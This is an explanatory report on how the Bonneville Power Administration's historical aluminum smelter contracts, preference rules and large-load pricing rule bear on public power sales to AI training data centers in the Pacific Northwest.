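# Public Power for AI Training Sites: What the Northwest's Aluminum Smelter Contracts Teach

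## Public power, aluminum smelters and AI training sites

Public power is electricity that government agencies and publicly owned or customer-owned utilities sell at or near cost. The sellers include city utilities, rural cooperatives and public utility districts with elected boards. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, most of these utilities buy wholesale from one federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration (Bonneville). According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the four-state body that plans the region's power supply, Bonneville sells the output of 31 dams and one nuclear plant, none of which it owns. It also runs the high-voltage lines that carry this power. In the opinion article *BPA must balance energy needs, affordability and salmon protections*, Kennedy, Hedges and colleagues (2026) write that Bonneville provides more than a third of the Northwest's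 electricity and about three-quarters of its transmission system.

From 1939 Bonneville also sold power to factories, most of them aluminum smelters, without a local utility in between. These customers are called direct service industries. Companies that build AI training sites, the data centers that exist mainly to train the most capable AI models, now want power from governments and public utilities in blocks as large as a smelter's or larger. The smelter contracts are the closest long precedent for such a deal. They cover who got the power first, what it cost, whose supply was cut in a dry year, and who paid when a plant shut. They also bear on the newer question of what a public seller can ask for in return.

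### Cheap power and the problem of sharing it

A public utility pays no dividends and can usually borrow more cheaply than a private company. The bigger advantage in the Northwest is that the dams burn no fuel and earlier customers have already paid for much of their construction.

A public seller that must charge cost cannot use price to decide who gets its power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that old dams produce 100 units of power at $30 each, a new plant could produce more at $90 each, and buyers want 150 units at $30. A private owner would raise the price until demand fell to 100 units. A public seller could instead choose which buyers get the 100 cheap units and send the rest elsewhere, or it could build the new plant and charge everyone the average cost of $50. In the second case, the original customers would pay $20 more per unit because new customers arrived. Either way, a statute,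 contract, queue or vote has to determine who is entitled to the cheap power from the dams.

The Northwest has argued before over access to low-cost federal power. By the early 1970s, most of the Columbia's hydropower had been developed, and forecasters expected shortages. As the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Draft Ninth Power Plan* (2026) recounts, the dispute broke out because power from new plants would clearly cost more. Bonneville's next utility contracts, which take effect in October 2028, build that cost difference into the rates. Each utility gets a fixed quantity of power at a rate based mainly on the cost of the existing system. If it wants Bonneville to supply more, it pays a second rate, currently tied to market prices.

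### Megawatts, average megawatts and firm power

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate at which a customer uses electricity. A megawatt-hour is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. Northwest planners mostly work in average megawatts (aMW). One aMW is one megawatt used continuously for a year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours, so the first smelter contract, for 32.5 aMW, came to 284,700 megawatt-hours a year.

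Confusing megawatts (MW) with average megawatts (aMW) leads to large errors, since few plants run at full capacity all the time. The Bonneville Power Administration's *2026 Pacific Northwest Loads and Resources Study* (2026), its annual forecast of supply and demand, lists 22,327 MW of maximum hydropower capacity in the federal system. In a dry year the same generators produce 6,610 aMW, less than a third of that, because the river does not carry enough water to run them all at once for long.

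Firm power is power that the seller must always deliver. Bonneville cannot guarantee how much water there will be, so it promises only what the dams would produce in poor conditions, which it defines as the tenth percentile of monthly output over thirty years of streamflow records. For the year from August 2026 to July 2027, that gives the 6,610 aMW. The forecast is 8,304 aMW with median water and 11,131 aMW with high water. The extra power is valuable and available in most years, but a factory cannot depend on it.

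Interruptible power is power that the seller may cut under stated conditions. The aluminum companies agreed that Bonneville could curtail a quarter of their supply in an emergency. They also agreed to use more power when other demand was low and less when it was high, which let the dams run at a steadier output. When a generator failed unexpectedly, Bonneville could ask its industrial customers to reduce their load temporarily to keep the grid in balance. A contract can be firm for most of a plant's needs and interruptible for the rest, and much of the later trouble with the smelters came from how people interpreted that boundary.

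### Two very large loads

A smelter makes aluminum from alumina, an oxide powder that refineries extract from bauxite ore. Workers feed the powder into steel pots lined with carbon, where it dissolves in a bath of molten cryolite, a fluoride salt, at roughly 950°C. Direct current flows from carbon blocks hanging in the bath to the floor of the pot, separating the oxygen from the aluminum. The oxygen reacts with the carbon blocks to form carbon dioxide, and liquid aluminum collects at the bottom, where workers siphon it off.

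Aluminum smelting uses electricity to drive the chemical reaction, so engineers can't eliminate most of the demand. Each aluminum atom needs three electrons, or about 2,980 ampere-hours per kilogram of metal. A pot operates at around 4.5 volts, so the minimum at that voltage is about 13.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and losses raise the practical figure to 14 or 15. Engineers wire a couple of hundred pots in series, so the same current runs through all of them. Two hundred pots at 4.5 volts and 150,000 amperes draw 135 MW, day and night. At 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, that first 32.5 aMW contract would supply enough power to make about 20,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, though plants of the 1930s used more electricity per tonne and would have made less.

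The current that smelts the aluminum also keeps the bath molten. A pot holds enough heat to get through a power cut of about an hour. After several hours the bath begins to freeze, and restarting a frozen line means digging out and often relining the pots, which can take months and cost a great deal. A smelter can therefore offer short interruptions at low cost, but long ones require shutting down part of the plant.

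An AI training site uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train one model, which is stored as a file of numbers. Each chip processes a share of the training data, then the chips exchange results over a fast network and make the same small adjustment to every copy of the model. This cycle often repeats within seconds. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it need more power. If each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs 1.5 kW, then 100,000 chips need 150 MW.

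The *Draft Ninth Power Plan* describes data centers as very large and relatively flat loads that arrive quickly. That is a fair description over a day or a season, and in this respect they resemble smelters. Over seconds, however, a training site's demand can fluctuate much more. The chips work in step, so when they all pause to exchange results or save their work, the whole site's demand can drop and then jump back. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 models in 2024. Operators can smooth these swings with batteries or dummy calculations, at some cost.

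Unlike a smelter, a training site has no molten metal to freeze when the power is cut. The software periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model, so the run can resume from the last copy. The owner loses the work done since then and the use of very expensive chips while they sit idle. A training site is therefore physically better suited to interruptible power than a smelter, but owners racing to finish a model have a commercial reason to refuse interruptions.

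AI training sites of several hundred megawatts are common, and the largest planned sites exceed a gigawatt (1,000 MW). In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a one-gigawatt training site called Prometheus that would start up in 2026, and another, Hyperion, that could grow to five gigawatts over several years. Crusoe, the developer of a site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, planned 1.2 gigawatts there, with the later buildings due in 2026. These figures are planned capacity, not metered use, and the difference matters in a power contract. A site with a 500 MW connection that runs at 80 percent on average uses 400 aMW, but the utility still has to hold 500 MW of lines and generation ready for it.

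The ten Northwest smelters used around 300 aMW each at full operation. A one-gigawatt AI training site running steadily would use about as much as three of them.

### The Northwest smelters from 1939

Bonneville Dam came into service in 1938. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history of the industry, J.D. Ross, the first administrator of the Bonneville Power Administration, thought aluminum smelters used too much power for the few people they employed. He wanted to keep them out of the region until the much larger Grand Coulee Dam was finished in 1941. But members of Congress were questioning the agency's low revenue, and aluminum was the quickest way to sell a lot of power. Ross died in March 1939. That December his successor, Paul Raver, signed a contract with Alcoa, the dominant American producer, for 32.5 average megawatts to supply a smelter at Vancouver, Washington.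 Bonneville completed its first transmission line from the dam to the town at about the same time.

The Second World War ended doubts about demand for the region's public power. Reynolds Metals opened a smelter at Longview in 1941. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that financed war factories, built others around the region and sold them cheaply to private firms after the war. Boeing's aircraft plants in Seattle used much of the metal. By one estimate, Grand Coulee alone supplied the electricity to make the aluminum in about a third of the planes that American factories built during the war.

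Aluminum output collapsed when World War II ended, then recovered quickly. The Northwest made 36 percent of the country's aluminum ingot in 1946 and 40 percent by the 1950s. The number of smelters grew to ten during the 1950s and 1960s, at sites ranging from Tacoma and Spokane to rural Goldendale and Columbia Falls, Montana. They employed around 11,000 people. That was a small share of the region's workforce, as Ross had predicted, but the jobs paid well and some of the towns had little other work. The Bonneville Power Administration also came to rely on the companies. It reported that direct service industries brought in $448 million in 1992, a quarter of its revenue.

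The 1980 Northwest Power Act gave the aluminum companies the long-term contracts they had wanted for years, but their power did not stay cheap for long. Bonneville was paying for part of a failed program of nuclear plants, and its rates rose by nearly 250 percent between 1979 and 1983. Newer smelters abroad had lower power and labor costs. In 1996 and 1997 the Northwest companies gave up part of their Bonneville contracts to buy on the open market, which was then cheaper. By the summer of 2001, after a West Coast power shortage had sent wholesale prices to ten or twenty times their usual level, all ten smelters had shut or were running only intermittently. A few came back, but Bonneville's sales to direct service industries were down to about 300 average megawatts in 2006.

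The last two smelters to operate were Alcoa's plants at Wenatchee and Ferndale, Washington. Sources differ on when they shut down. According to the Council's history, Alcoa idled both in 2016. Bonneville dates Ferndale's closing to 2019, but Alcoa announced it in April 2020. The one remaining direct service customer is a paper mill, Port Townsend Paper, which Bonneville expects to use an average of 11 megawatts each year through 2036.

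Accounts also disagree about how big the load was at its height, partly because they count different things.

| Peak figure | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 aMW | Use by all Bonneville's direct service industries, aluminum and other, in 1995 | Bonneville Power Administration |
| 3,000 aMW | Bonneville's load from the same group of customers in the same year | Northwest Power and Conservation Council |
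| 3,150 aMW | Electricity use of the Northwest aluminum industry alone, whoever supplied it; no year given | Northwest Power and Conservation Council |

The 3,150 figure is compatible with either of the others, since smelters bought some power elsewhere. The 2,500 and 3,000 figures cannot both be right, and neither body explains how it reached its number. The Council's history also gives 1,425 MW as 40 percent of what the smelters had once contracted for, which implies contracts of about 3,560 MW. So the companies had rights to more power than they normally used, and that difference became expensive in 2001.

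The sources disagree even more on the number of customers. The Council gives a peak of 15 direct service customers, 11 of them aluminum plants, while Bonneville gives 35 customers in 1995. The eleventh aluminum plant could be a rolling mill, since the Council's wording covers those as well as smelters. The gap between 15 and 35 may come from one source counting companies and the other counting separate plants or contracts, but that is a guess.

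### How much power the region has now

The smelters came to the Northwest when it had surplus power, but AI companies are arriving as Bonneville forecasts shortages. Its April 2026 study projects that in low-water conditions the federal system will fall short of firm demand in every August-to-July year from 2027 to 2036, by 408 to 931 aMW. For 2027, it projects obligations of 7,825 aMW and net resources of 7,290 aMW.

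The whole region, including private utilities, starts slightly ahead and then slides.

| Operating year | Regional surplus or deficit, low water (aMW) |
| --- | --- |
| 2027 | +337 |
| 2028 | +84 |
| 2029 | −767 |
| 2031 | −2,135 |
| 2036 | −3,514 |

Even the surplus depends on Bonneville's generous assumption that all uncommitted output from the region's independent power plants, 2,558 aMW in 2027, will be available to the Northwest. The plants' owners can sell that power to California or anywhere else transmission lines reach. Without it, the 2027 surplus becomes a deficit of about 2,200 aMW.

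Low water is a deliberately cautious basis. On median water, the federal system has a surplus in all ten years and the region does not fall short until 2034. Annual averages also hide differences within the year. In 2027, on low water, Bonneville expects to be 1,593 aMW short in the second half of April, when its nuclear plant is down for refueling and upgrade work and the snow has not yet melted, but to have a surplus of 1,319 aMW in June. A customer that could stop in April and run in June would be far easier to serve.

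The *Draft Ninth Power Plan*, which the Council released for comment on August 12, 2026, covers the next twenty years. Demand grew by 0.1 percent a year in the 2010s and by roughly 1.7 percent a year over the last five years. It was over 22,000 aMW in 2025, and the Council projects about 30,000 to more than 40,000 aMW by the mid-2040s. Bonneville forecasts 25,626 aMW of retail demand for 2027, too large an increase over the Council's 2025 figure to be two years' growth, so the two series should not be joined. To keep up with demand through 2032, the Council recommends, among other things, 9,000 MW of renewables, 5,200 MW of storage and 2,100 MW of gas plants. The region has not built that fast in recent years. Utility forecasters reached a similar view in April. The American Public Power Association (2026) quotes the head of their planning group, Crystal Ball, who described a shift from surplus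 "towards not having enough power at critical times."

Data centers account for much of the growth and much of the uncertainty about it. The Council made three forecasts for data centers and chip factories. The high forecast assumes that every announced project arrives on schedule. The middle forecast, depending on the area, either continues the growth of the past four years or takes 80 percent of what utilities expect. The low forecast cuts further. Bonneville lowered its near-term demand forecast between 2025 and 2026, mainly because it was less sure about new large industrial customers, and it warns that this uncertainty could change the results drastically.

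The caution is reasonable because the region has overestimated demand before. In the 1970s its planners projected rapid growth, started five nuclear plants in Washington State to meet it, and finished one. The *Draft Ninth Power Plan* opens with that episode and states that the Northwest is still paying for it. If the AI forecasts are also too high, building to meet the forecast shortage could leave the region with another set of plants without customers. If they are right, the region's entire forecast surplus for 2027, which includes good-faith assumptions, would supply about a third of a one-gigawatt site.

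## Who has first claim on public power

When power is short, the order in which buyers may claim it matters as much as the price. Congress set that order for the Northwest mainly in two statutes, the Bonneville Project Act of 1937 and the Northwest Power Act of 1980. The 1937 act allowed private factories to buy federal power but did not entitle them to it. The 1980 act gave the existing smelters a right to new contracts and barred any new factory from joining them.

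### Public bodies and cooperatives first

Section 4 of the 1937 Act requires Bonneville's administrator to give "preference and priority" to public bodies and cooperatives. Public bodies are states, counties, cities and public power districts. Cooperatives are nonprofit groups of citizens that supply their members as close to cost as possible. Under this rule, which is still federal law, if a public body and a private company submit competing applications for power, the administrator must grant the public one.

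Public power was still at an early stage in 1937, so Congress gave communities time to organise. Until 1942 Bonneville had to keep at least half of the dam's energy available for public buyers, and it could sell the unclaimed part only temporarily. It could not turn down a public application merely because the applicant had not yet sold its bonds. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, such preferences are meant partly to pass the benefit of public rivers to the public through nonprofit sellers, and partly to keep private interests from controlling power development.

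The 1937 Act also let Bonneville sell to "private agencies and persons", including those that would use the power themselves, and the smelters bought under that clause. A smelter could buy only the power that public bodies had not applied for, even if that left nothing. Once signed, however, its contract was binding for up to twenty years. Congress required contracts with private utilities to let Bonneville cancel on five years' notice if public buyers were likely to need the power. It did not require this in contracts with factories, so a smelter's signed contract was more secure than a private utility's.

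Bonneville had good reason to sign contracts with the smelters. A witness told Congress in 1937 that households drew on their supply only 20 to 25 percent of the time, while electrochemical plants ran at 50 to 90 percent and could cover the cost of the dams. The testimony appears in *Discussion Paper on BPA's Options for Post-2006 Policies* (2002), in which the smelter owners Alcoa and Golden Northwest Aluminum argued for new contracts. They also quote a Bonneville employee, Sam Moment, who thought the aluminum revenue had given public utilities time to win their lawsuits and buy out private companies. The owners had an interest in that version of history, but the sales were certainly large. Industrial customers took more than 60 percent of Bonneville's energy in 1945 and about 36 percent in the early 1960s. In 1964 Congress put Northwest buyers, including smelters, ahead of buyers in other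 regions, because new storage dams in Canada had made it attractive to send power to California.

### The shortage of the 1970s and the 1980 bargain

For decades Bonneville's problem had been to find customers. *The Pacific Northwest Electric Power Planning and Conservation Act*, a law review article of 1980, described an era of abundance that had "abruptly ended". The U.S. Supreme Court later set out the steps in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Central Lincoln Peoples' Utility District* (1984). In 1973 Bonneville announced that it would offer private utilities no new contracts for firm power. In 1975 it signed contracts with the smelters that let it interrupt a quarter of their supply "at any time", and it warned them that it would probably not renew these contracts as they ran out between 1981 and 1991. In 1976 it told even its preference customers, the public and cooperative utilities, that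 it could not cover their growth after July 1, 1983. (Bonneville dates the formal notices to private utilities to 1975.)

Becoming a public body was now the surest way to get cheap federal power. About 80 percent of consumers in Washington State already had access to this power through preference customers, compared with 20 percent in Oregon, where private utilities served most homes. Areas with private utilities began to form public ones. Every new public utility would have the same priority as the old ones, and the 1937 Act contained no clear method for dividing a shortage among them, so years of lawsuits looked likely.

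Congress responded in 1980 by letting Bonneville expand its supply. Until then Bonneville had sold the output of federal dams and could buy power only to cover short-term gaps. The Northwest Power Act let it buy power long term from plants owned by others, but not build or own plants itself. Public and private utilities could both ask Bonneville to cover the firm demand that their own plants could not meet. The act also required Bonneville to offer each existing direct industrial customer a long-term contract for the amount of power in its 1975 contract. Bonneville offered these customers twenty-year contracts.

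In return for this security, the smelters' supply became part of Bonneville's reserves, so Bonneville could cut it to protect firm deliveries to others. The smelters also financed the residential exchange, a program to lower household bills at private utilities.

Suppose a private utility produces power at an average cost of $50 per megawatt-hour and Bonneville's price is $20. Under the exchange, Bonneville buys a million megawatt-hours for household use from the utility for $50 million and sells the same amount back for $20 million, though no electricity has to move. The utility must pass the $30 million it gains to its residential customers, and Bonneville loses the same amount. Congress at first told Bonneville to recover that loss through the rate it charged the smelters. Spread over 20 million megawatt-hours of smelter purchases, the loss would add $1.50 to the price per megawatt-hour.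 The program started with half of each utility's household demand and reached all of it in 1985.

The smelters accepted these terms because their alternatives were poor. Bonneville had already told them not to expect renewal, and Congress had made it hard for a smelter to move to a local public utility and get the cheap rate there.

Alcoa and Golden Northwest Aluminum argued in 2002 that the bargain was permanent. They reasoned that because the Act bars Bonneville from charging public utilities for the exchange, there would be no lawful way to fund it without smelters, so Bonneville had to keep selling to them. The financial link was real in 1980. But the Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, uses "shall offer" only for the initial contracts and merely authorises Bonneville to make other sales to these customers. The exchange has also outlived the smelters. Bonneville Power Administration's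 *Provider of Choice Policy* (2024) still includes exchange costs in the rate for new resources.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 1984

The first dispute over the bargain was about the quarter of the smelters' power that could be interrupted. Under the 1975 contracts, public utilities could claim that quarter even if they already had enough firm power. They took it when they shut down their own plants, either for maintenance or because federal power was cheaper. The Court also understood them to concede that they used it to free up their own power for sale to buyers who could not purchase from Bonneville. In the new contracts of 1981, Bonneville promised to interrupt that quarter only to protect firm deliveries. The public utilities lost a cheap supply and sued.

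They won in the federal appeals court. The judges found no explicit exception to the preference that Congress had preserved in the 1980 Act and held the contracts invalid (opinion on Justia). The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in June 1984.

The public utilities' first argument was that power with fewer interruptions is more power, so the smelters were getting more than the 1975 amount. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, answered that "amount" meant kilowatts, as it had in the 1975 contracts, which dealt with interruptions in separate clauses. He also pointed out that the second quarter of the smelters' supply had become easier to interrupt. If interruptibility counted toward the amount, keeping the old terms for the top quarter would have left the smelters with less than in 1975.

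The second argument rested on preference, since Congress had made all sales under the 1980 Act subject to it. Blackmun read preference as a rule for choosing between competing applications when the administrator has power to allocate. Here Congress itself had allocated the power, so there was nothing to compete for. The public utilities' reading would also have made the promised contracts worthless, because nothing in the law separated the top quarter of a smelter's supply from the other three, and preference would have applied to all of it. Congress had wanted a different result from the one preference produced: "preference was the perceived problem, not the chosen solution."

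Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the distinction between the quantity and the quality of power was meaningless. In the years before the Act, Bonneville had delivered about two-thirds of the interruptible quarter of the smelters' power, so they had received roughly 91 percent of their contract amounts. The new contracts virtually guaranteed 100 percent, a gain of about 27 aMW for a 300 aMW smelter. Public utilities could otherwise have claimed that power. Stevens had the stronger practical argument, since a plant that runs more hours uses more energy. The majority's strongest reply was that Congress had known about the new terms, because committee reports copied Bonneville's description of them.

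The majority also deferred heavily to Bonneville's reading of the Act, which the agency had helped to draft. The Supreme Court abandoned its general practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. The 1984 ruling stands, but Bonneville could expect less leeway in a new dispute of this kind.

In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the smelters' victory to their initial contracts. The public utilities' preference would govern any later contract with the smelters, and it would govern surplus power even while the initial contracts ran. The case also shows that preference applies to uncommitted power. Once Bonneville or Congress has committed power to a buyer, the contract determines who can interrupt it and when.

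### An AI site applies today

An AI company cannot contract to buy power directly from Bonneville, as Alcoa did in 1939, because the 1980 Act bars such sales to any industrial customer that had no contract with Bonneville on December 5, 1980. Buying an old smelter site would not restore the smelter's eligibility either, because Bonneville's position is that an entity loses its eligibility when it stops being a direct customer. Even the last direct customer, Port Townsend Paper, has no guarantee of another contract after September 2028. Bonneville will first analyse whether a sale would benefit its other customers.

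The company has to buy from a local utility. If that utility is public or cooperative, Bonneville must offer to supply its firm demand beyond its own resources, including the data center's demand. Bonneville had no such obligation to serve the smelters before 1980. The 1937 preference rule applies to the utility selling the power, whoever the final user is, so a rule meant especially for households and farms could bring federal power to a company training AI models.

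Congress foresaw the problem with factories and dealt with it through price. The U.S. Code (1997) defines a new large single load as a facility that raises a utility's power needs by 10 aMW or more in any twelve consecutive months, unless the utility had contracted for or committed to the load before September 1, 1979. Bonneville may not supply such a load at the priority firm rate, the cheap rate for public utilities. The utility either pays Bonneville's new resource rate, which reflects the cost of additional power, or finds power elsewhere.

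The Bonneville Power Administration lists several reasons for the rule. Members of Congress from the Northeast feared that cheap federal power would draw factories away from their states, and the rule was critical to winning their votes. Private utilities in the Northwest did not want public utilities to attract new industry with lower rates. The rule also kept smelters from going to public utilities, protected the dams' output for homes and farms, and pleased conservation groups because new factories would pay the cost of new power.

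### A 100 aMW site under the large-load rule

Suppose a public utility district's existing customers use 60 aMW, all at the priority rate. A company wants to build an AI training site there that would use 35 aMW in its first year, 80 in its second and 100 from its third.

The district must notify Bonneville before the load arrives. Bonneville then decides what counts as the facility and measures its consumption at the site's own meters over twelve-month periods. According to Bonneville Power Administration's *New large single load* (2020), a utility whose federal supply follows its demand can treat the site as a planned large load from the beginning, and either pay the new resource rate or supply the site with other power. Alternatively, it can pay the priority rate for the first year and wait for the measurement. If the district chose to wait and the site used 35 aMW that year, Bonneville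 would bill the district at the higher rate back to the start of the period. If the district had failed to report the site, it would also owe interest and late charges.

The higher rate applies to the full 35 aMW, including the first 10. It also applies automatically to the 45 aMW added in the second year and the 20 aMW added in the third. The district's other 60 aMW stays at the priority rate. At full size the site uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so each $10 per megawatt-hour by which the new resource rate exceeds the priority rate costs $8.76 million a year. The site keeps this status unless it permanently removes the equipment, so even if it later shrank to 5 aMW, that power would still be ineligible for the priority rate.

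The rule leaves a few ways to stay below the threshold.

Bonneville allows a facility to add up to 9.9 aMW a year at the priority rate, indefinitely. At that pace, a site would reach 100 aMW in its eleventh year, and few AI companies would wait that long. A company that did would also have to avoid idling the site by choice, because a restart that adds 10 aMW over the previous year counts as new growth. Bonneville adjusts only for interruptions beyond the owner's control.

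Bonneville may treat separate operations as separate facilities, each with its own 10 aMW allowance. It considers ownership, location, metering, billing, the product and whether the parts depend on one another, but gives these factors no fixed weights. Eleven buildings using about 9 aMW each would all stay under the limit. But if one company owns them all and their chips work together to train one model, they look very much like a single facility. A campus that rents space to unrelated companies would have a better case for separate treatment, though still an uncertain one.

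Bonneville subtracts the output of on-site renewable or cogeneration plants from the site's load if the owner permanently commits them to it. A 100 aMW site would need at least 90.1 aMW from such plants to fall below the threshold, or about 360 MW of solar panels averaging a quarter of their capacity. If the owner later withdrew the plants for any reason within its control, the site's whole load would count.

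Bonneville has rejected other proposals. In 1992 it considered the case of a Montana plant, once a direct industrial customer, that wanted to move to a cooperative. Bonneville refused a contract limiting the cooperative's supply to 9.9 aMW a year, because it counts all the power the plant uses, whoever supplies it. In 1986, when Bonneville had surplus power, some customers proposed serving part of a large load with the surplus while the rest moved to the priority rate in yearly steps of 9.9 MW. Many in the region objected, and Bonneville rejected the plan. It later sold surplus to large loads for a limited period, after which they returned to the new resource rate.

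The law changes the rate for large new loads but does not forbid the sale, although people often describe the rule as a ban. *A Climate Hawk's Guide to Northwest Data Centers* (Moore, 2025), for example, says that public utilities may not use Bonneville's power for new loads with capacities above 10 MW. The threshold actually applies to yearly growth in average use rather than capacity, so a 12 MW building that runs at 80 percent uses 9.6 aMW and stays below it. For some utilities, the effect is still close to a ban. Utilities with Slice/Block contracts take a percentage of the federal system's output plus a fixed amount, and Bonneville requires them to supply new large loads from other sources.

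### Contracts after 2028 and "growth pays for growth"

Bonneville has signed the new utility contracts, which run from October 2028 through 2044. Each utility will pay the Tier 1 rate for power up to a fixed cap. If it grows beyond that cap, it can buy more from Bonneville at the Tier 2 rate and can also use power from elsewhere. In the 2024 policy behind these contracts, Bonneville asked each utility to decide once, shortly after receiving its cap, which part of that growth Bonneville would have to plan for. The utility could later reduce that part once, with at least three years' notice and possibly a fee.

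The cap makes slow growth less attractive. A site that adds 9.9 aMW a year still qualifies for the priority rate, but if its utility has used up its cap, the extra power comes at the Tier 2 price. The large-load rule still applies alongside the cap.

| Buyer | Claim on Bonneville's power from October 2028 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public or cooperative utility, up to its cap | Bonneville must supply | Tier 1, the lowest |
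| The same utility, ordinary growth above the cap | Bonneville must supply the part the utility has assigned to it | Tier 2 |
| The same utility, for a new large single load | Bonneville supplies on request, except to Slice/Block customers | New resource |
| Private utility | May request supply for demand beyond its own resources; Bonneville can recall the power for public utilities | New resource |
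| Port Townsend Paper | None; Bonneville may offer a contract | Industrial |
| New direct industrial customer | Barred | None |

In a declared shortage, federal law also bars Bonneville from cutting the public utilities' combined entitlement below the firm capability of the existing federal system.

The Bonneville Power Administration's *Strategic Plan 2026–2030*, published in August 2026, sums up the agency's approach to large loads as "growth pays for growth." The plan reports more than 40 gigawatts of requests to connect large loads. If every project were real and ran at full capacity, together they would use nearly twice as much electricity as the whole region did in 2025. Bonneville intends to seek money from customers in advance, encourage them to bring their own generators, and either assign costs directly to new large loads or charge them market prices for access to its lines.

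These are goals, and Bonneville still has to turn them into rates and contract terms. It has also held workshops on a separate policy for connecting large facilities. In comments on the proposal, Columbia River PUD, a small public utility in Oregon, backed a threshold of 20 MW per facility. Access to the lines could become a harder limit for AI sites than the new resource rate, since a company that brings its own power plant avoids that rate but still needs a connection. At his swearing-in, Administrator Travis Kavulla said that Bonneville could not pretend to accommodate every large request and should give scarce capacity to the "highest value uses" (*Remarks by Travis Kavulla, BPA Administrator and Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). Under the test Congress adopted for power in 1937, by contrast, priority depends only on who is buying.

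### How much of the problem moves to local utilities

The smelter contracts committed a large part of a public seller's cheap supply to a few companies, and other customers then needed that power. The 1980 Act prevents AI sites from causing the same problem, because a site cannot get its own federal contract and its arrival does not reduce the Tier 1 power that households elsewhere receive. Kavulla pointed out that after the 1970s the region met most of its growth in demand with power freed by smelter closures. "We are all out of the headroom," he said. A new user therefore needs new supply, and the rule makes its utility pay for that supply separately.

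The risk then falls on the utility. It has to buy from Bonneville at the new resource rate or find power itself, and under the 2024 policy its choice is final for the rest of the contract. That could commit the utility until 2044 for a customer whose plans may change in two years. The large-load rule doesn't require the site to post a deposit, sign for a minimum term or pay an exit fee. The utility's board has to negotiate those protections itself with a company that has far more money and staff.

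Moore found that six of more than a hundred utilities in Oregon and Washington took nearly all the new data center load between 2013 and 2023. Two were private companies, Portland General Electric and PacifiCorp. The other four were public or cooperative, and their total load grew by 554 percent at Umatilla Electric Cooperative, 142 percent at Northern Wasco County PUD, 74 percent at Douglas County PUD and 52 percent at Grant County PUD. If the use of Umatilla's 2013 members had stayed the same, they would account for only about 15 percent of its present sales. Five of the six utilities now rely much more on wholesale markets, where prices can rise quickly. WIRAB's *Large Load Technical Resource for State Regulators*, a 2026 guide from an advisory body for the western grid, describes single requests of 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW, which can rival a whole utility system.

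There is a case for leaving the decision to local boards. A local board answers to the people who would pay for a mistake, and a bad contract in one county need not raise rates across four states, as a bad contract with Bonneville could. Some boards have used this freedom well. Kavulla praised the many Bonneville customers whose retail rates require large users to pay directly for additional supply. But a small utility has few other customers to share a loss with, and its neighbors may be competing for the same project.

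The federal rule also does not control power that a utility generates itself. Grant County PUD owns dams on the Columbia, and Moore describes it selling hydropower to technology companies while buying replacement power on the market. Congress limited how much of that cost a utility can pass to Bonneville. When Bonneville works out how much power it must supply, it counts the plants the utility already used for its own customers. The utility generally cannot remove those plants from the calculation without Bonneville's consent unless they wear out or it loses them. This limit now matters in practice because Bonneville Power Administration's *Contract High Water Mark Implementation Policy* (2025), on how Bonneville sets the Tier 1 caps, treats Grant as a utility returning to claim a share of federal hydropower.

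## Choosing among applicants when there is not enough power

Preference law ranks buyers by type, so it can put a city utility ahead of a smelter, but it gives no basis for choosing between two smelters or two data centers that want the same megawatts. A seller can serve applicants in the order they applied, sell to the highest bidder, score applicants against published criteria, or let a minister or board decide case by case. Bonneville's first administrator, J.D. Ross, had a criterion in mind before the agency signed its first smelter contract, and that criterion applies equally well to AI sites.

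### Ross's objection to the smelters

Ross judged factories by how many people they would employ for the power they used, and smelters did badly on that test. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, in the project's first annual report, in 1938, he named industry and national defense as important uses of the dam's electricity but did not mention aluminum.

The agency dropped Ross's test within a year, because Congress was pressing it for revenue and a smelter could buy a large block of power at once. Paul Raver, who signed the Alcoa contract after Ross's death, had a good case for it in 1939. Ross's test compares one use of power with another, and Bonneville had few other customers then. Water that did not run through the turbines for Alcoa would mostly have gone over the dam and earned nothing. By the 1970s public utilities wanted more power than Bonneville could promise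 them, and the smelters already held long contracts. A seller with a surplus today could face the same shortage later, so it has reason to ask who else may want the power in the fifteenth year of a contract.

### Jobs per average megawatt

At full operation, the Northwest aluminum industry employed about 11,000 people and used 3,150 average megawatts (aMW), which is about 3.5 jobs per aMW. In February 2026, Meta announced a campus at Lebanon, Indiana, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt and about 300 permanent jobs. The comparison below assumes that the campus will use 80 percent of its capacity on average.

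| | Northwest aluminum industry | Meta, Lebanon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent jobs | 11,000 | 300 |
| Average use (aMW) | 3,150 | 800 (assumed) |
| Jobs per aMW | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Megawatt-hours per job per year | 2,500 | 23,400 |
| Yearly cost per job of a $10 discount per megawatt-hour | $25,000 | $234,000 |

The result does not depend much on how much of its capacity the campus is assumed to use. It would have 0.3 jobs per aMW if it ran at full capacity all year, and 0.6 at half capacity. The smelters that Ross thought provided too few jobs employed roughly nine times as many people as the campus would for the same electricity. The last row matters most to a public seller, because each job uses so much power that a small discount per megawatt-hour becomes a large subsidy per job.

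The measure leaves out construction work. Meta expects about 4,000 construction workers at the peak. If that many worked for three years, they would do 12,000 years of work, as much as the permanent staff would do in forty. The actual total would be lower, because crews build up and leave gradually, but still substantial. The 11,000 figure also leaves out the workers who built the smelters.

Tax revenue can matter more to a county than payroll. Meta plans to spend more than $10 billion in Lebanon, Indiana, and a project of that size can greatly expand a small county's property tax base. The amount the public collects depends on the exemptions it has granted. Indiana, for example, exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment.

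The value of the product is the hardest to measure. A trained AI model can be useful and profitable all over the world, while most of the pay and profit goes to people far from the site. The same was true of wartime aluminum. A strict jobs test in 1941 would have excluded plants whose metal went into military aircraft. There is no agreed way to convert that kind of value into points, so an official who includes it has to make a judgment about national priorities.

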